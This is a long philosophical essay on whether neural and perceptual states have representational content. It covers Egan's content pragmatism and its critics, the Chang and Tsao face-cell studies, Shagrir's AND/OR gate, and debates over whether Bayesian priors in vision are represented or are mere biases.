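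### The theory proper and the gloss

Egan's simplest example is the adder. Suppose a circuit receives inputs of about 2 volts and 3 volts and produces about 5 volts. Two mappings let us describe this as addition. The realization function groups physical states into vehicles, for example by treating everything from 1.8 to 2.2 volts as the same state. The interpretation function then assigns that state the number 2. The numbers are a compact way to describe what the voltages do, since an engineer who knows that the circuit adds can predict its output for inputs nobody has tried.

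Egan calls these numbers mathematical content and distinguishes them from cognitive content, which concerns the things an organism deals with, such as edges, flies or the position of a hand. The reaching mechanism that Shea discusses subtracts the hand's position from the target's. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction. The two calculations have the same mathematical content but different cognitive content.

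Egan calls the core of a theory of how we see or reach the "theory proper". It specifies the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, the algorithm, the structures on which the algorithm operates, and ultimately how neurons realise them. It also includes facts about the normal environment, such as which external conditions regularly accompany which inner states. Egan thinks this is enough to explain why the organism usually succeeds and occasionally fails. She assigns statements like "this cell represents an edge" to a "gloss", an informal commentary on the theory.

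The gloss is still useful. Researchers start by asking how we see what is around us, and a theory about mathematical functions does not obviously answer that question until someone connects the functions with edges and surfaces. Talk of content also lets us sort the runs of a mechanism into accurate ones and mistakes, and helps us keep track of what is happening at each stage. Sometimes it stands in for a theory that nobody has yet worked out, as when a researcher says that something in the visual cortex represents edges before she knows which structure does it or how.

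Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan. He regards "representing an edge" as loose talk that sorts inner structures by their role in processing, and he thinks we should not conclude that they represent anything. Egan replies that to describe a mechanism as computing a function just is to treat its inputs and outputs as representing numbers. She also thinks that without the gloss, we would lose the link between the theory and the ability it is meant to explain.

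### The edge detector in another world

Her main example comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In his theory, an early stage of vision takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes

∇²G ∗ I

Here I is the image, G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function that blurs it, and ∇², the Laplacian, measures how quickly the rate of change is changing. A simplified version works on a single row of points. We blur the row by replacing each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. We then get the output at each point by adding the two neighbouring blurred values and subtracting twice the point's own blurred value.

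| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After blurring | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The output changes sign between positions 4 and 5, where the light jumps from 10 to 50. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing. In our world, a jump that appears at several degrees of blurring usually comes from the boundary of an object, or from a change in its surface or in the light falling on it, so computing this function helps an animal see.

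The filter's arithmetic can be described without reference to boundaries. Egan points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or in an auditory system, where it might smooth a signal produced by sound. Theorists would then give its states a different cognitive content. If its output did not help with any task, theorists might give its states no cognitive content.

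Egan develops the point with Visua, an imaginary mechanism that computes depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. On Earth its states correlate with edges, so a textbook says that they represent edges. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate has states that correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there see what is around them. When a publisher asks for one edition that will sell on both planets, the textbook's author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers now need an appendix to find out how they see edges. Egan concludes that the first edition said "edges" because that suited readers on Earth.

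A liberal can accept much of this. If content depends on history and use, then Visua's states represent edges and its twin's represent shadows, and both are facts about the mechanisms in their surroundings. The duplicate therefore shows only that the vehicle alone does not fix the content. Egan must also claim that only the audience favours "edge" over "edgedow" on Earth. A teleosemanticist would deny this, because Visua's ancestors survived by responding to edges and never encountered the shadows on Twin Earth.

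Egan's account also allows for error. In low light, Visua may respond to a shadow on Earth as it normally does to an edge. It has computed the same function as always, so it misrepresents the shadow only relative to the task of seeing what is where. A purely mathematical error would require a malfunction, such as the filter giving 12 when the correct output was 10.

### Which purpose chooses the frog's content?

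Egan thinks that the right content for the frog's brain state depends on what we want to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, "frog food" suits an account of how the mechanism helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works. Even after we choose what to explain, the frog's state correlates with temporal stages of flies just as well as with flies. We say "fly" because our language has a word for flies and no ordinary word for their stages.

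Neander argues in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that these purposes do not compete. Her example is the toad, which hunts things that move like worms. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what toads eat, but the description can be true even if no toad represents anything as prey. What the toad represents matters only when we want to explain how it recognises things, so that purpose should decide the content. Considering several of the toad's abilities does not produce rival contents either. The same cells help the toad tell what an object is and roughly where it is, and a state can be right about one and wrong about the other.

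This is a good reply to the argument from the frog. It shows that an explanation of toad vision would favour one content over the others, but not that the explanation needs any content. Orlandi (2026), reviewing the book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that even if we cannot specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that our interests alone determine what they represent. Some candidate contents are worse than others because of how the mechanism works and where the toad lives. Egan agrees that the mechanism must fit the world, and denies only that this fit is enough to single out one content.

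### Two conditions for explanatory content

Heemskerk draws from Egan's papers two conditions that content must meet to belong in the theory proper. The individuation condition requires scientists to classify inner states partly by their content, so that a change of content would mean a change in the system itself. The natural-relation condition requires some natural relation between a state and what it represents to fix the content, independently of the scientists' purposes. Egan thinks content meets neither condition, because the edge detector stays the same when its content changes, and the frog's state bears several natural relations to several things.

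The individuation condition is stricter than Burge's test, which requires only that an explanation rely on accuracy. It may be too strict. An astronaut weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon, though she herself has not changed, and her weight still helps explain how high she can jump. Without disputing the conditions, Heemskerk argues that content meets them in at least one study, which Le Chang and Doris Tsao published in 2017.

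### Face cells in monkeys

Chang and Tsao wanted to know how a monkey's brain encodes individual faces. They took 200 faces from an online database and marked landmarks on each by hand. They used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most from one face to another, and kept the first 25 combinations for shape. The first combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 described appearance, such as skin texture and colour, with the effects of shape removed. They could then describe each face with 50 numbers, and generate new faces to show the monkeys by choosing those numbers at random.

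The researchers recorded from single cells in two areas that respond mainly to faces, one in the middle of the inferotemporal cortex and one further forward. They found that a cell's response was close to a weighted sum of the face's numbers:

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + b

The f's describe the face, the c's describe the cell, and b is a constant. The c's together make up the cell's axis, and the sum of the products is the dot product of the axis and the face. On average, each cell responded to about 6 of the 50 dimensions.

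Suppose that just two shape numbers and two appearance numbers describe a face, that one face has the values (2, 1, 1, 4), and that b is 0. A shape cell with the axis (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and an appearance cell with the axis (0, 0, 3, 1) gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7. If a change in skin colour raises the third number from 1 to 2, the appearance cell's response rises to 10 and the shape cell's stays at 7. The shape cell's response also stays at 7 for some changes of shape, such as a change to the face (3, −2, 1, 4), because 3 × 3 + 1 × (−2) = 7.

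Many faces can therefore produce the same response in a cell, but each cell's response gives one equation about the face. Without noise, 50 cells with sufficiently different axes would be enough to determine all 50 numbers. Chang and Tsao used about 200 cells to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the faces the monkeys had seen. Cells in the middle area mostly encoded shape, and those further forward mostly encoded appearance, although both areas contained some of each.

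Heemskerk argues that the study meets the individuation condition because Chang and Tsao treat shape cells and appearance cells as two types even though both compute the same function, a dot product. Location cannot distinguish them, because both types occur in both areas. One could object that the functions differ, since (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1) are different axes. Heemskerk replies that these numbers depend on which features of faces a cell responds to, not on any mathematical principle, and that without mentioning those features we could not say what the cell contributes to recognising anyone.

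He then imagines that all faces become as flat as mannequins' and that each one makes its own sound instead. If the cells come to encode the sounds, the monkeys either can no longer recognise faces or recognise them by a different method. In both cases, he says, a change of content has changed the system.

For the natural-relation condition, he appeals to limits of the brain itself, which don't depend on any scientist's purposes. A cell can encode only what the senses can detect, and it can pass on only what the rest of the brain can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal respond to anything above 50 as if it were 50. The animal could not tell green from blue, so the difference is not part of the content, even though a scientist with an electrode could detect it.

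Heemskerk also thinks that only carefully defined terms can name contents of this kind. Chang and Tsao define "shape" by their landmarks and components, but they never define "face". He therefore concedes that describing the cells as representing faces is a gloss, as Egan would say.

### What the face cells show

The argument for the individuation condition is weaker than it looks, because the story of the noisy mannequins changes the monkey as well as the world, since the monkey's cells now receive signals from its ears. Egan's twins suggest a fairer test, in which only the world changes. In a world where light bends so that a wide face sends the eye the pattern that a narrow face sends here, and vice versa, a cell that fires most for wide faces here would fire most for narrow faces. If content is the shape of the face in the world, the cell's content would be different there, but the monkey's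 brain would work exactly as it does here and the monkey would tell individuals apart just as well. Heemskerk could say that scientists would have to write down a different axis for the cell, which his definition counts as a change to the system, but the definition would then count a change in the light as a change in the monkey.

Heemskerk is right that "it computes a dot product" does not explain how a monkey recognises anyone. But Egan's theory proper also contains facts about which outside properties correlate with which inner states, so it seems able to include the fact that one cell's firing correlates with shape and another's with skin colour. Heemskerk says that the theory proper would mention only faces here, and that shape is a tighter fit. But a tighter fit is still a correlation, which is the kind of fact the theory proper already contains.

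The natural-relation condition fares better, because what a cell responds to and what other cells can decode from it do not depend on anyone's purposes. A cell's response alone does not favour Chang and Tsao's 50 coordinates over others, since rotating the axis and the list of numbers together leaves the dot product unchanged. But the choice of coordinates need not depend only on our purposes, because many cells respond mainly to shape or mainly to appearance, and coordinates that mixed the two would hide this. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* suggests a different description for the forward area. In that study, researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of monkeys in photographs, and found that the cells responded mostly to single local features.

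Chang and Tsao thought it likely that the monkey's brain decodes what they decoded, but nobody has shown that it does, and Heemskerk says the hypothesis needs further testing. In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) doubt that the cells serve to recognise individuals. They cite an older study in which destroying a region that contains many of a monkey's face cells barely affected its ability to tell faces apart, but badly impaired its ability to tell where someone was looking. They also complain that Chang and Tsao's study had no test that could have failed. Spoken words probably produce different firing patterns in a monkey's auditory cortex, and researchers might be able to reconstruct the words from those patterns, but that would not explain how people understand language.

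More recent work from Tsao's group makes it harder to assign each cell one fixed axis. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. For up to about 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, face cells used roughly the same axis as they did for objects, and this axis mainly separated faces from everything else. Then the axis changed within 20 milliseconds, and in 62 percent of the cells in the middle area it clearly reversed in the two main dimensions. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces. The study used features from an artificial network instead of Chang and Tsao's 50 numbers, so it does not refute the division into shape and appearance. But the same firing rate can correspond to different features at different moments, so any process that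 uses the cells' output would have to take the timing into account.

Chang and Tsao's results show that the cells encode a set of measurable dimensions, and that an explanation of face recognition should probably mention them. The results do not show that the cells' states can be accurate or inaccurate. If a cell gives 9 where the formula predicts 7, the difference counts as noise in the model, and nothing in the study requires us to call it a mistake about the face. A liberal would count this information as content once someone showed that the monkey used it. Egan could accept the same finding and add it to the theory proper without mentioning content.

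### Finding the vehicles

Other critics doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists cannot find the vehicles without first assigning content, because the brain is full of signals and nothing marks out some of them as vehicles. Researchers choose a variable, such as the onset of a cue, look for activity that correlates with it, and provisionally treat that activity as representing it. As they refine the hypothesis, they may decide that the vehicle is the timing of the spikes rather than their rate, or a population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies think that if content guides every step, placing it outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either realism about content or pragmatism about vehicles too.

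Egan says in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the two confuse the variable with the content. The onset of a cue is an event in the world, and its causal relation to the firing is part of the theory proper. Only the further step from "this firing goes with the cue" to "this firing represents the cue" needs a gloss. Talk of content may help researchers find a vehicle without being part of what they find. This seems right as far as it goes, since scientists often reach a result with the help of an idea they later drop.

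A reader of Egan's summary raised a related objection. The abilities that cognitive science explains, such as recognising prey or knowing where a cup is, already involve content, and even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" interprets it. The reader asked how a theory could then select the relevant correlations without presupposing content. Egan agrees that the abilities involve content but denies that the explanation must. Similarly, an explanation of why lemon juice tastes sour can describe acids and receptors without mentioning sourness.

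But Egan also says that which correlations matter depends partly on what we want to explain. The reader concluded that our purposes then affect the whole theory, not just the gloss. Egan could answer that our purposes determine only which facts we mention. They are why we care whether a cell responds to movement, but they don't make it respond. A realist can say the same about content. Perhaps the frog's state has several contents, and our purposes only determine which one we talk about. Neander similarly suggests that a content might be real relative to a method of explanation. To rule this out, Egan has to show that the contents themselves, not just our choice among them, depend on us.

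Ramsey worries that if everything looks like a mere causal relay, the theory has explained representation away. Egan welcomes this result. She expects a complete theory of the mind to do without content, just as biochemistry explained life without a vital force. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, doubts that this tells us much about content, because if science admits only causal relations from the start, the absence of content from its theories is a result of that rule and not a discovery.

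### One gate, two functions

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that content helps determine what a mechanism computes. He describes a gate with two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1 or 1 = 1 | 0 and 0 = 0 |
| high | low | high | 1 or 0 = 1 | 0 and 1 = 0 |
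| low | high | high | 0 or 1 = 1 | 1 and 0 = 0 |
| low | low | low | 0 or 0 = 0 | 1 and 1 = 1 |

The same gate computes OR if high voltage stands for 1, and AND if low voltage does. The gate could control a mechanical arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grip. If a touch produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves when something touches either side. If a touch produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, it moves only when something touches both sides. OR explains the arm's movements in the first case, and AND explains them in the second. Shagrir thinks the difference lies in what the voltages represent. If that is right, and if content is a gloss, the computation is partly a gloss too.

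In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that ordinary causal facts are enough. Once we know which voltages the sensors send and how the gate responds to them, we know when each arm will move, and there is no further fact to settle about what represents what. She is right that the causal facts tell us when each arm will move, but the facts that separate OR from AND here lie outside the gate, in the wiring to the sensors and the motor. This fits poorly with her claim that a mechanism computes its function regardless of its surroundings, even those inside the organism. She could say that the pattern of high and low voltages stays the same, and that "OR" and "AND" are two ways of describing it. But then it is hard to see why the mathematical content belongs in the theory proper while the cognitive content does not.

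Egan compares mathematical content to measurement. Water at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is in the water, but both scales capture real relations between temperatures. On this comparison, OR and AND would be something like two scales. Orlandi asks why we should then call the numbers content at all, since nobody thinks that water represents 20. A realist would also say that the mapping predicts the system's behaviour so well because the system really computes with states that have content. Egan can reply that it predicts well because it follows causal relations, as a thermometer's scale does.

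Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had another content. Perhaps the filter in the eye and a similar filter in the ear are in different kinds of states, because they have different jobs. An aneroid barometer, which responds to air pressure, can count as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on how we use it, so we can classify by use as well as by mechanism. Egan therefore cannot assume that scientists don't classify brain states by use, although the example does not show that they must.

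Kirchhoff raises a different doubt about vehicles in his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*. No brain computes the Laplacian exactly, because the function assumes infinite precision and leaves out random variation, and he concludes from this that we should not be realists about the vehicles either. This inference seems hasty. Astronomers often treat planets as points, though no planet is one, and they do not doubt that planets exist.

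### Purposes and the intentional stance

If content depends on what theorists want to explain, it depends on states that themselves have content, such as wanting to explain how frogs see. Neander considers this a very large problem. Either the theorists' purposes have content in their own right, which the pragmatist has not explained, or they too have it only relative to someone's purposes. Egan takes the second option, at least in part. In the book she treats everyday talk of beliefs as another gloss, which uses a sentence to pick out a complex of causes in a person. But a gloss on the theorist's purposes would itself have to serve a purpose. Egan can say that there are only causes behind every gloss, and that they operate whether or not anyone glosses them. It is less clear that causes alone can make one gloss more useful than another, if being useful means serving someone's purpose.

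Daniel Dennett faced a similar problem with a view that starts from behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We can predict a chess computer's next move without knowing how its program works, by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do in its position. There may be no separate state inside the computer for each belief we ascribe to it. Dennett thought the patterns we find this way are real, because someone who tracked only the physical parts would miss them.

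Egan and Dennett both connect content with what interpreters find useful, but Egan denies that her view is a version of his. She holds that a theory posits representations only if it identifies vehicles inside the system that have their effects whether or not anyone interprets them. Two chess programs might always make the same moves, one by searching through possible continuations and the other by looking up positions in a vast table. On Dennett's view, we would ascribe the same beliefs to both, but on Egan's, we would have to look inside before saying that either contained a representation of a threat to its queen, and we might find one only in the program that searches.

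## Whether the stages and assumptions of perception have content, or only the percept

Vision poses the same problem as the two chess programs, because we can predict what someone will see without knowing what happens inside the visual system. Vision scientists often describe visual processing as Bayesian, meaning that it weighs hypotheses about the world against sensory evidence. If that description is literally true, many states have content before the person sees anything, but if it is only a good way to predict percepts, perhaps only the percept has content.

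### From a pattern of light to a percept

Although many different scenes can send the same light to the eye, people usually see one thing and go on seeing it. Bayesian models explain this by combining a hypothesis's prior with its likelihood, which is how probable the image would be if the hypothesis were true. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the image. For a shaded disc that could be a bump or a hollow,

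P(bump | image) = P(image | bump) · P(bump) / [ P(image | bump) · P(bump) + P(image | hollow) · P(hollow) ]

Suppose the disc is slightly brighter at the bottom. Light from above falls on the upper side of a bump and the lower side of a hollow, so if light usually comes from above, a hollow is more likely to produce this image. Let the likelihoods be 0.6 for a hollow and 0.3 for a bump. But suppose the system also treats bumps as more common, with a prior of 0.8 for a bump and 0.2 for a hollow. Then

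P(bump | image) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

The person sees a bump, although the shading alone favoured a hollow by two to one. If the prior probability of a bump had been 0.6, the posterior probability of a bump would have been 0.43, and the person would have seen a hollow.

This calculation's preference for bumps is in the prior, while its assumption that light comes from above is implicit in the likelihoods. Orlandi's version puts the light into the hypotheses, which are "a bump lit from above" and "a hollow lit from below". Both would produce exactly the same image, so their likelihoods are equal and the priors alone decide between them.

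### The same percepts without a prior

Here are the results for three discs, with the same priors as before:

| Disc | Likelihood if a bump | Likelihood if a hollow | Posterior for a bump | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly brighter at the top | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.89 | bump |
| Slightly brighter at the bottom | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.67 | bump |
| Much brighter at the bottom | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.31 | hollow |

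A second system could store only the first and last columns. It goes into its "bump" state when it receives the first or second disc, and into its "hollow" state when it receives the third. It does not store the 0.8 or anything about how common bumps are. The two systems give the same answer to every disc, so a Bayesian model that perfectly predicts the first system's answers will also perfectly predict the second's.

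The difference shows only when we change something. If we lower the first system's prior to 0.6, it sees the middle disc as a hollow, and it would do the same with any other disc that it had only narrowly seen as a bump. To get the same result in the second system, we would have to find and rewrite the entry for each of those discs.

A brain is unlikely to contain a table of every possible image, but there are more realistic alternatives. Gross points out in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception* that updating the probabilities of many hypotheses would take a great deal of computation. Many researchers therefore think that Bayesian models describe the task vision performs, while the brain uses a procedure that needs less computation and gives roughly the same results. Many of the procedures they have explored involve chance but do not represent probabilities. For example, a system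 could go into its "bump" state two times out of three without having any state that represents two thirds.

### Does the signal do the work?

Orlandi thinks that priors explain much less than Bayesians suppose. The calculation started with only two hypotheses, a bump and a hollow, but the image is compatible with endlessly many, including a flat disc painted to look shaded. The prior that light comes from above is too general to pick out those two. The visual system supposedly also has more specific priors, about faces, colours and contours, but something has to activate the relevant ones, and Orlandi thinks that only the incoming signal could do this. If the signal can reduce endless possibilities to two, perhaps it can reduce them to one.

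Orlandi supports this with natural scene statistics, a research programme that measures large numbers of photographs to learn what usually causes a given pattern on the retina. The programme has found that edge segments pointing in roughly the same direction usually belong to the same contour, and people tend to see them that way. It also explains why a grey dot looks darker on a light background than on a dark one. In natural scenes, a patch with bright surroundings is usually bright too. If it is less bright than its surroundings would suggest, it is probably a darker surface in strong light. On Orlandi's view, people see the dot as darker because of this regularity in the world, and we don't need to add that the visual system knows about it.

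Jakob Hohwy, who defends a Bayesian view of the brain, drew the opposite conclusion in a discussion of Orlandi's paper. If the visual system has very strong priors about basic features of the world, it needs only a little evidence to settle on one interpretation, so the signal would seem to determine the interpretation by itself.

The regularity in the world cannot fully explain what we see, because a creature with different wiring could look at the same discs and see hollows. Something in the brain has to suit the regularity. Orlandi accepts this, and also accepts that the brain develops tendencies that Bayesian models describe well. The more important disagreement is over whether those tendencies, and the states they operate on, have content.

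### Detectors and biases

For Orlandi, a representation must be able to misrepresent, must guide action, and must have some independence from what is currently stimulating the senses. The percept of a bump on a flat page qualifies. It misrepresents the page, it can lead someone to reach out and touch the bump, and it stands for something that isn't there.

Orlandi argues that the states before the percept do not have representational content. Activity in the retina, the optic nerve and the primary visual cortex tracks the light now reaching the eye and triggers later activity, but it does not guide what the person does. Orlandi calls such states detectors and compares them with the magnetosomes in bacteria.

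In predictive processing, a popular family of Bayesian models, higher stages of vision predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower ones send back the errors in those predictions. Orlandi thinks this gives the early states less content about the world, because an error signal is about a mismatch inside the brain. The same goes for the simulated input that a hypothesis generates for comparison with the real input.

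A commenter on the paper suggested that a detector could be a representation if a bias in the visual system acted as its consumer, much as in Millikan's theory. Orlandi replied that this notion of representation is too liberal, since it would include states of the immune and digestive systems. This reply will not persuade Artiga, who has already accepted implications of that kind.

States before the final percept may also meet Orlandi's own requirements. Orlandi says that a state is sufficiently independent if it stands for a whole object when part of the object is hidden. Suppose an intermediate stage of vision fills in the hidden part of a contour before the person recognises the object. That stage would stand for something absent from the stimulation, and the filled-in contour could be wrong. To exclude it, Orlandi would have to claim that it does not guide action. But it does guide action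 through the percept, so it is not obvious why only the last state in the series should count.

Priors are a different case because they are not passing states. Orlandi thinks they are biases, meaning features that make the system more likely to go from one state to another. In the brain, a bias could be a connection that makes one group of neurons more likely to fire when another does. Orlandi compares priors to valves. A prior makes one outcome more probable than another, but it does not combine with premises the way an assumption in an argument does. Priors also seem to operate only within perception. For example, the prior about lighting is that light comes from above and slightly to the left, but people are not aware of assuming this and cannot use it in other reasoning. Illusions also persist after people learn the truth, and Orlandi considers such resistance to evidence a sign of bias.

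Bayesian models also fit the activity of retinal ganglion cells in salamanders and rabbits. Orlandi thinks these cells represent nothing, and concludes that a system can behave as if it were testing hypotheses without doing so. Artiga would reject the example because he thinks retinal ganglion cells do represent. But Orlandi's conclusion does not depend on the retina, because the second system in our example also behaves as if it had a prior.

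Hohwy objected that a prior is not a mere bias, because Bayes' rule determines how much influence it should have. Gross describes a case that illustrates this. Drivers tend to speed up in fog, because things seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. On a Bayesian explanation, the visual system has a prior that favours slow speeds, and this prior counts for more when the signal is less reliable. Suppose the prior favours 0 kilometres an hour, the signal corresponds to 60, and the estimate is an average weighted by reliability. If the signal gets nine times the weight of the prior in clear air, the estimate is (9 × 60 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 54. If it gets only three times the weight in fog, the estimate is (3 × 60 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 45.

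A fixed bias that always subtracted 6 from the signal would not behave like this. But a spring that pulls a needle toward zero also has more effect when the opposing force is weaker, and nobody thinks the spring represents the most likely reading. Hohwy's point shows that priors are well-regulated biases and that their operation counts as inference in the statistician's sense, but it does not show that they have content.

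### Burge on stages and principles

Burge agrees with Orlandi about the assumptions but not about all the stages. As we saw with lightness, he thinks the visual system's transformations follow principles that the system does not represent. On this view, "light comes from above" describes how the system gets from one state to another, and the system need not have a state that means this. He also denies that perception starts from premises. In a passage quoted in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, he writes that "sensation does not play the role of data or evidence."

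But Burge also holds that some states before the final percept have content, as in his example of seeing a face. So one can deny that the assumptions of perception are represented without agreeing with Orlandi that only the percept represents.

### Rescorla's realism about priors

*Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla 2024) takes the Bayesian description much more literally. When a Bayesian model explains something well, Rescorla thinks we have good reason to believe it at least approximately describes real mental states and processes. These include credences, or degrees of belief. A credence has to be in some hypothesis, so a prior of 0.8 must be a prior that something is the case, such as that there is a bump. He concludes that Bayesian models use representational states both to describe what they explain and to explain it.

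Orlandi reports Rescorla's reply to the worry about where the hypotheses come from. A physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the force acting on it without explaining why that force exists, and a Bayesian can likewise start from a limited set of hypotheses. Orlandi answers that the cases differ because Bayesians want to explain how the visual system gets from many possibilities to one, so it doesn't help to assume that the system has already narrowed endlessly many to two. This seems right if the model has to explain the whole reduction. But the calculation still explains why someone sees a bump and not a hollow, which is something we wanted to know.

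A realist about priors does not have to expect a stored number. Rescorla distinguishes priors that a system encodes explicitly from those it encodes implicitly. For example, a system would encode the 0.8 explicitly if it had a separate state for that number and multiplied the state's value by the likelihood, and implicitly if the prior were built into how it gets from images to posteriors.

Implicit encoding answers the objection that nobody has found anything like a sentence about light in the visual cortex, but the standard for it may be too easy to meet. Suppose our second system stored the posteriors 0.89, 0.67 and 0.31. Anyone who knew the likelihoods could work out a prior of 0.8, but someone who assumed different likelihoods would work out a different prior. For example, a prior of 0.5, with likelihoods that favour a bump by two to one, also gives 0.67 for the middle disc. If the system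 has only a connection between images and posteriors, there seems to be no fact about which prior it encodes. The realist therefore needs evidence that the prior contributes separately and can change while the rest stays the same.

Rescorla's general account of credence does not settle the matter either. Like most Bayesians, he treats credence as basic and does not try to say what it takes to have one. That is reasonable for building models, but it leaves him without a test for distinguishing a credence from one of Orlandi's biases.

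Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, deny that the success of Bayesian models shows that priors are real. They agree that brains have to deal with uncertainty, but point out that there are several other mathematical ways to represent it, such as using ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. They deny that the Bayesian approach is simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals, and consider it debatable whether the evidence favours it overall. They suggest that it is popular partly because statisticians and computer scientists had already developed many tools for it. They recommend that philosophers remain agnostic or sceptical about whether priors exist. Orlandi's doubt is different, since priors could be real and still be biases.

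### A threshold that works as a prior

In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Alex Kiefer argues that perception really is inference. He borrows a modest notion of inference from Gilbert Harman, on which we infer when we revise our views to fit together better while changing as little as possible. The revision need not be conscious or deliberate, and the states involved need not be structured like sentences. But those states must be capable of being true or false, since inference is supposed to lead from truths to truths.

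Kiefer's clearest example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit is either on or off, and represents a hypothesis as true when it is on. The chance that a unit is on depends on its total input x:

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is Bayes' rule in another form if x is the logarithm of the prior odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In our example, the prior odds of a bump are 0.8 to 0.2, so their logarithm is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 to 0.6, so its logarithm is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The total is about 0.69, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.69) ≈ 0.67, the same posterior as before. The 1.39 is in the unit's threshold, which determines how readily the unit turns on without any input, and the −0.69 is in the strength of its connection to a unit that responds to the shading.

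No one disputes how this mechanism works, but Orlandi and Kiefer interpret it differently. Orlandi would consider the threshold a good example of a bias, and engineers call it a bias term. Kiefer thinks that thresholds and connections hold the background knowledge the system uses to draw conclusions from evidence. Kiefer's view does not require us to call this knowledge a belief, as long as the shorter-lived states it connects have content and the steps between them are inferential.

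Kiefer argues that those states have content because the network as a whole resembles the world in its structure, as a map does. Its units stand for causes and influence one another as those causes do, and each unit gets its content from its place in the network. When someone dreams or imagines something, the same states can stand for what is absent. Kiefer complains that Orlandi overlooks this explanation of content. Orlandi does discuss maps, but asks whether a single prior is like a map. A single prior may be no more like a map than a single line on a map is.

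In *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* (2021), Marco Facchin argues against the representational reading of predictive processing. He applies conditions for representation that defenders of that reading accept to the "brain" of a simple robot that works by predictive processing, and argues that none of its parts meets them. If he is right, a system can work by predictive processing without containing representations, though this doesn't settle whether human vision contains them.

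### Moving the light

Some experiments have tried to change a prior. In the most relevant one, Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst tried to shift the assumption that light comes from above. They reported the experiment in a journal article, *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004), and also described its design in a conference abstract, *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004).

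People looked with one eye at shaded discs at various angles and said whether each was convex or concave. From these answers, the researchers worked out where each person assumed the light was, which was roughly overhead. The participants then trained on discs they could touch as well as see, which felt as they would if the light were 30 degrees to one side of where that person had assumed it was.

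For example, suppose someone assumes that light comes from straight above, and sees a disc whose brightest point is 100 degrees clockwise from the top. If the disc is a bump, the light must be 100 degrees from overhead. If it is a hollow, the light must come from the opposite side, which is 80 degrees from overhead and so closer to the assumed direction, so the person sees a hollow. A light 30 degrees clockwise from the top is 70 degrees from the direction a bump requires and 110 degrees from the direction a hollow requires, so during training this disc would look like a hollow but feel like a bump.

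Afterwards, the participants judged discs by sight alone again, and their assumed light direction had shifted slightly. Before and after training, they had also judged how light or dark the surfaces of something like a folded card were. They never trained on this task, but their judgements in it changed too.

This transfer is evidence against a system like our second one, at least if it has separate tables for shape and lightness. If touching the discs had only rewritten the entries for discs, the card should have looked the same as before. The result suggests that judgements of shape and lightness share something adjustable, which affects both in the way an assumption about the light would. A realist about priors needs this kind of separate contribution.

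Orlandi can accept all of this and call the shared thing a bias. A car whose steering pulls to the left will do so both in a car park and on a motorway, without representing anything about either. Orlandi also expects biases to change with exposure to a different environment, which is roughly what the training provided. The shift transferred from one visual task to another, so this transfer does not show that the prior is available outside perception.

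But the comparison with the car leaves out the effect of the training, which moved the participants' assumed direction of the light toward the direction that would have made their judgements of the discs correct. If someone left the laboratory with an assumption that was 10 degrees off, the size of the error would help explain which bumps they mistook for hollows. On Shea's account, the assumption seems to represent the direction of the light, much as the reaching mechanism represents the direction of the target. A conservative will want more than this, but it is a better reason to ascribe content than the success of the Bayesian model alone.

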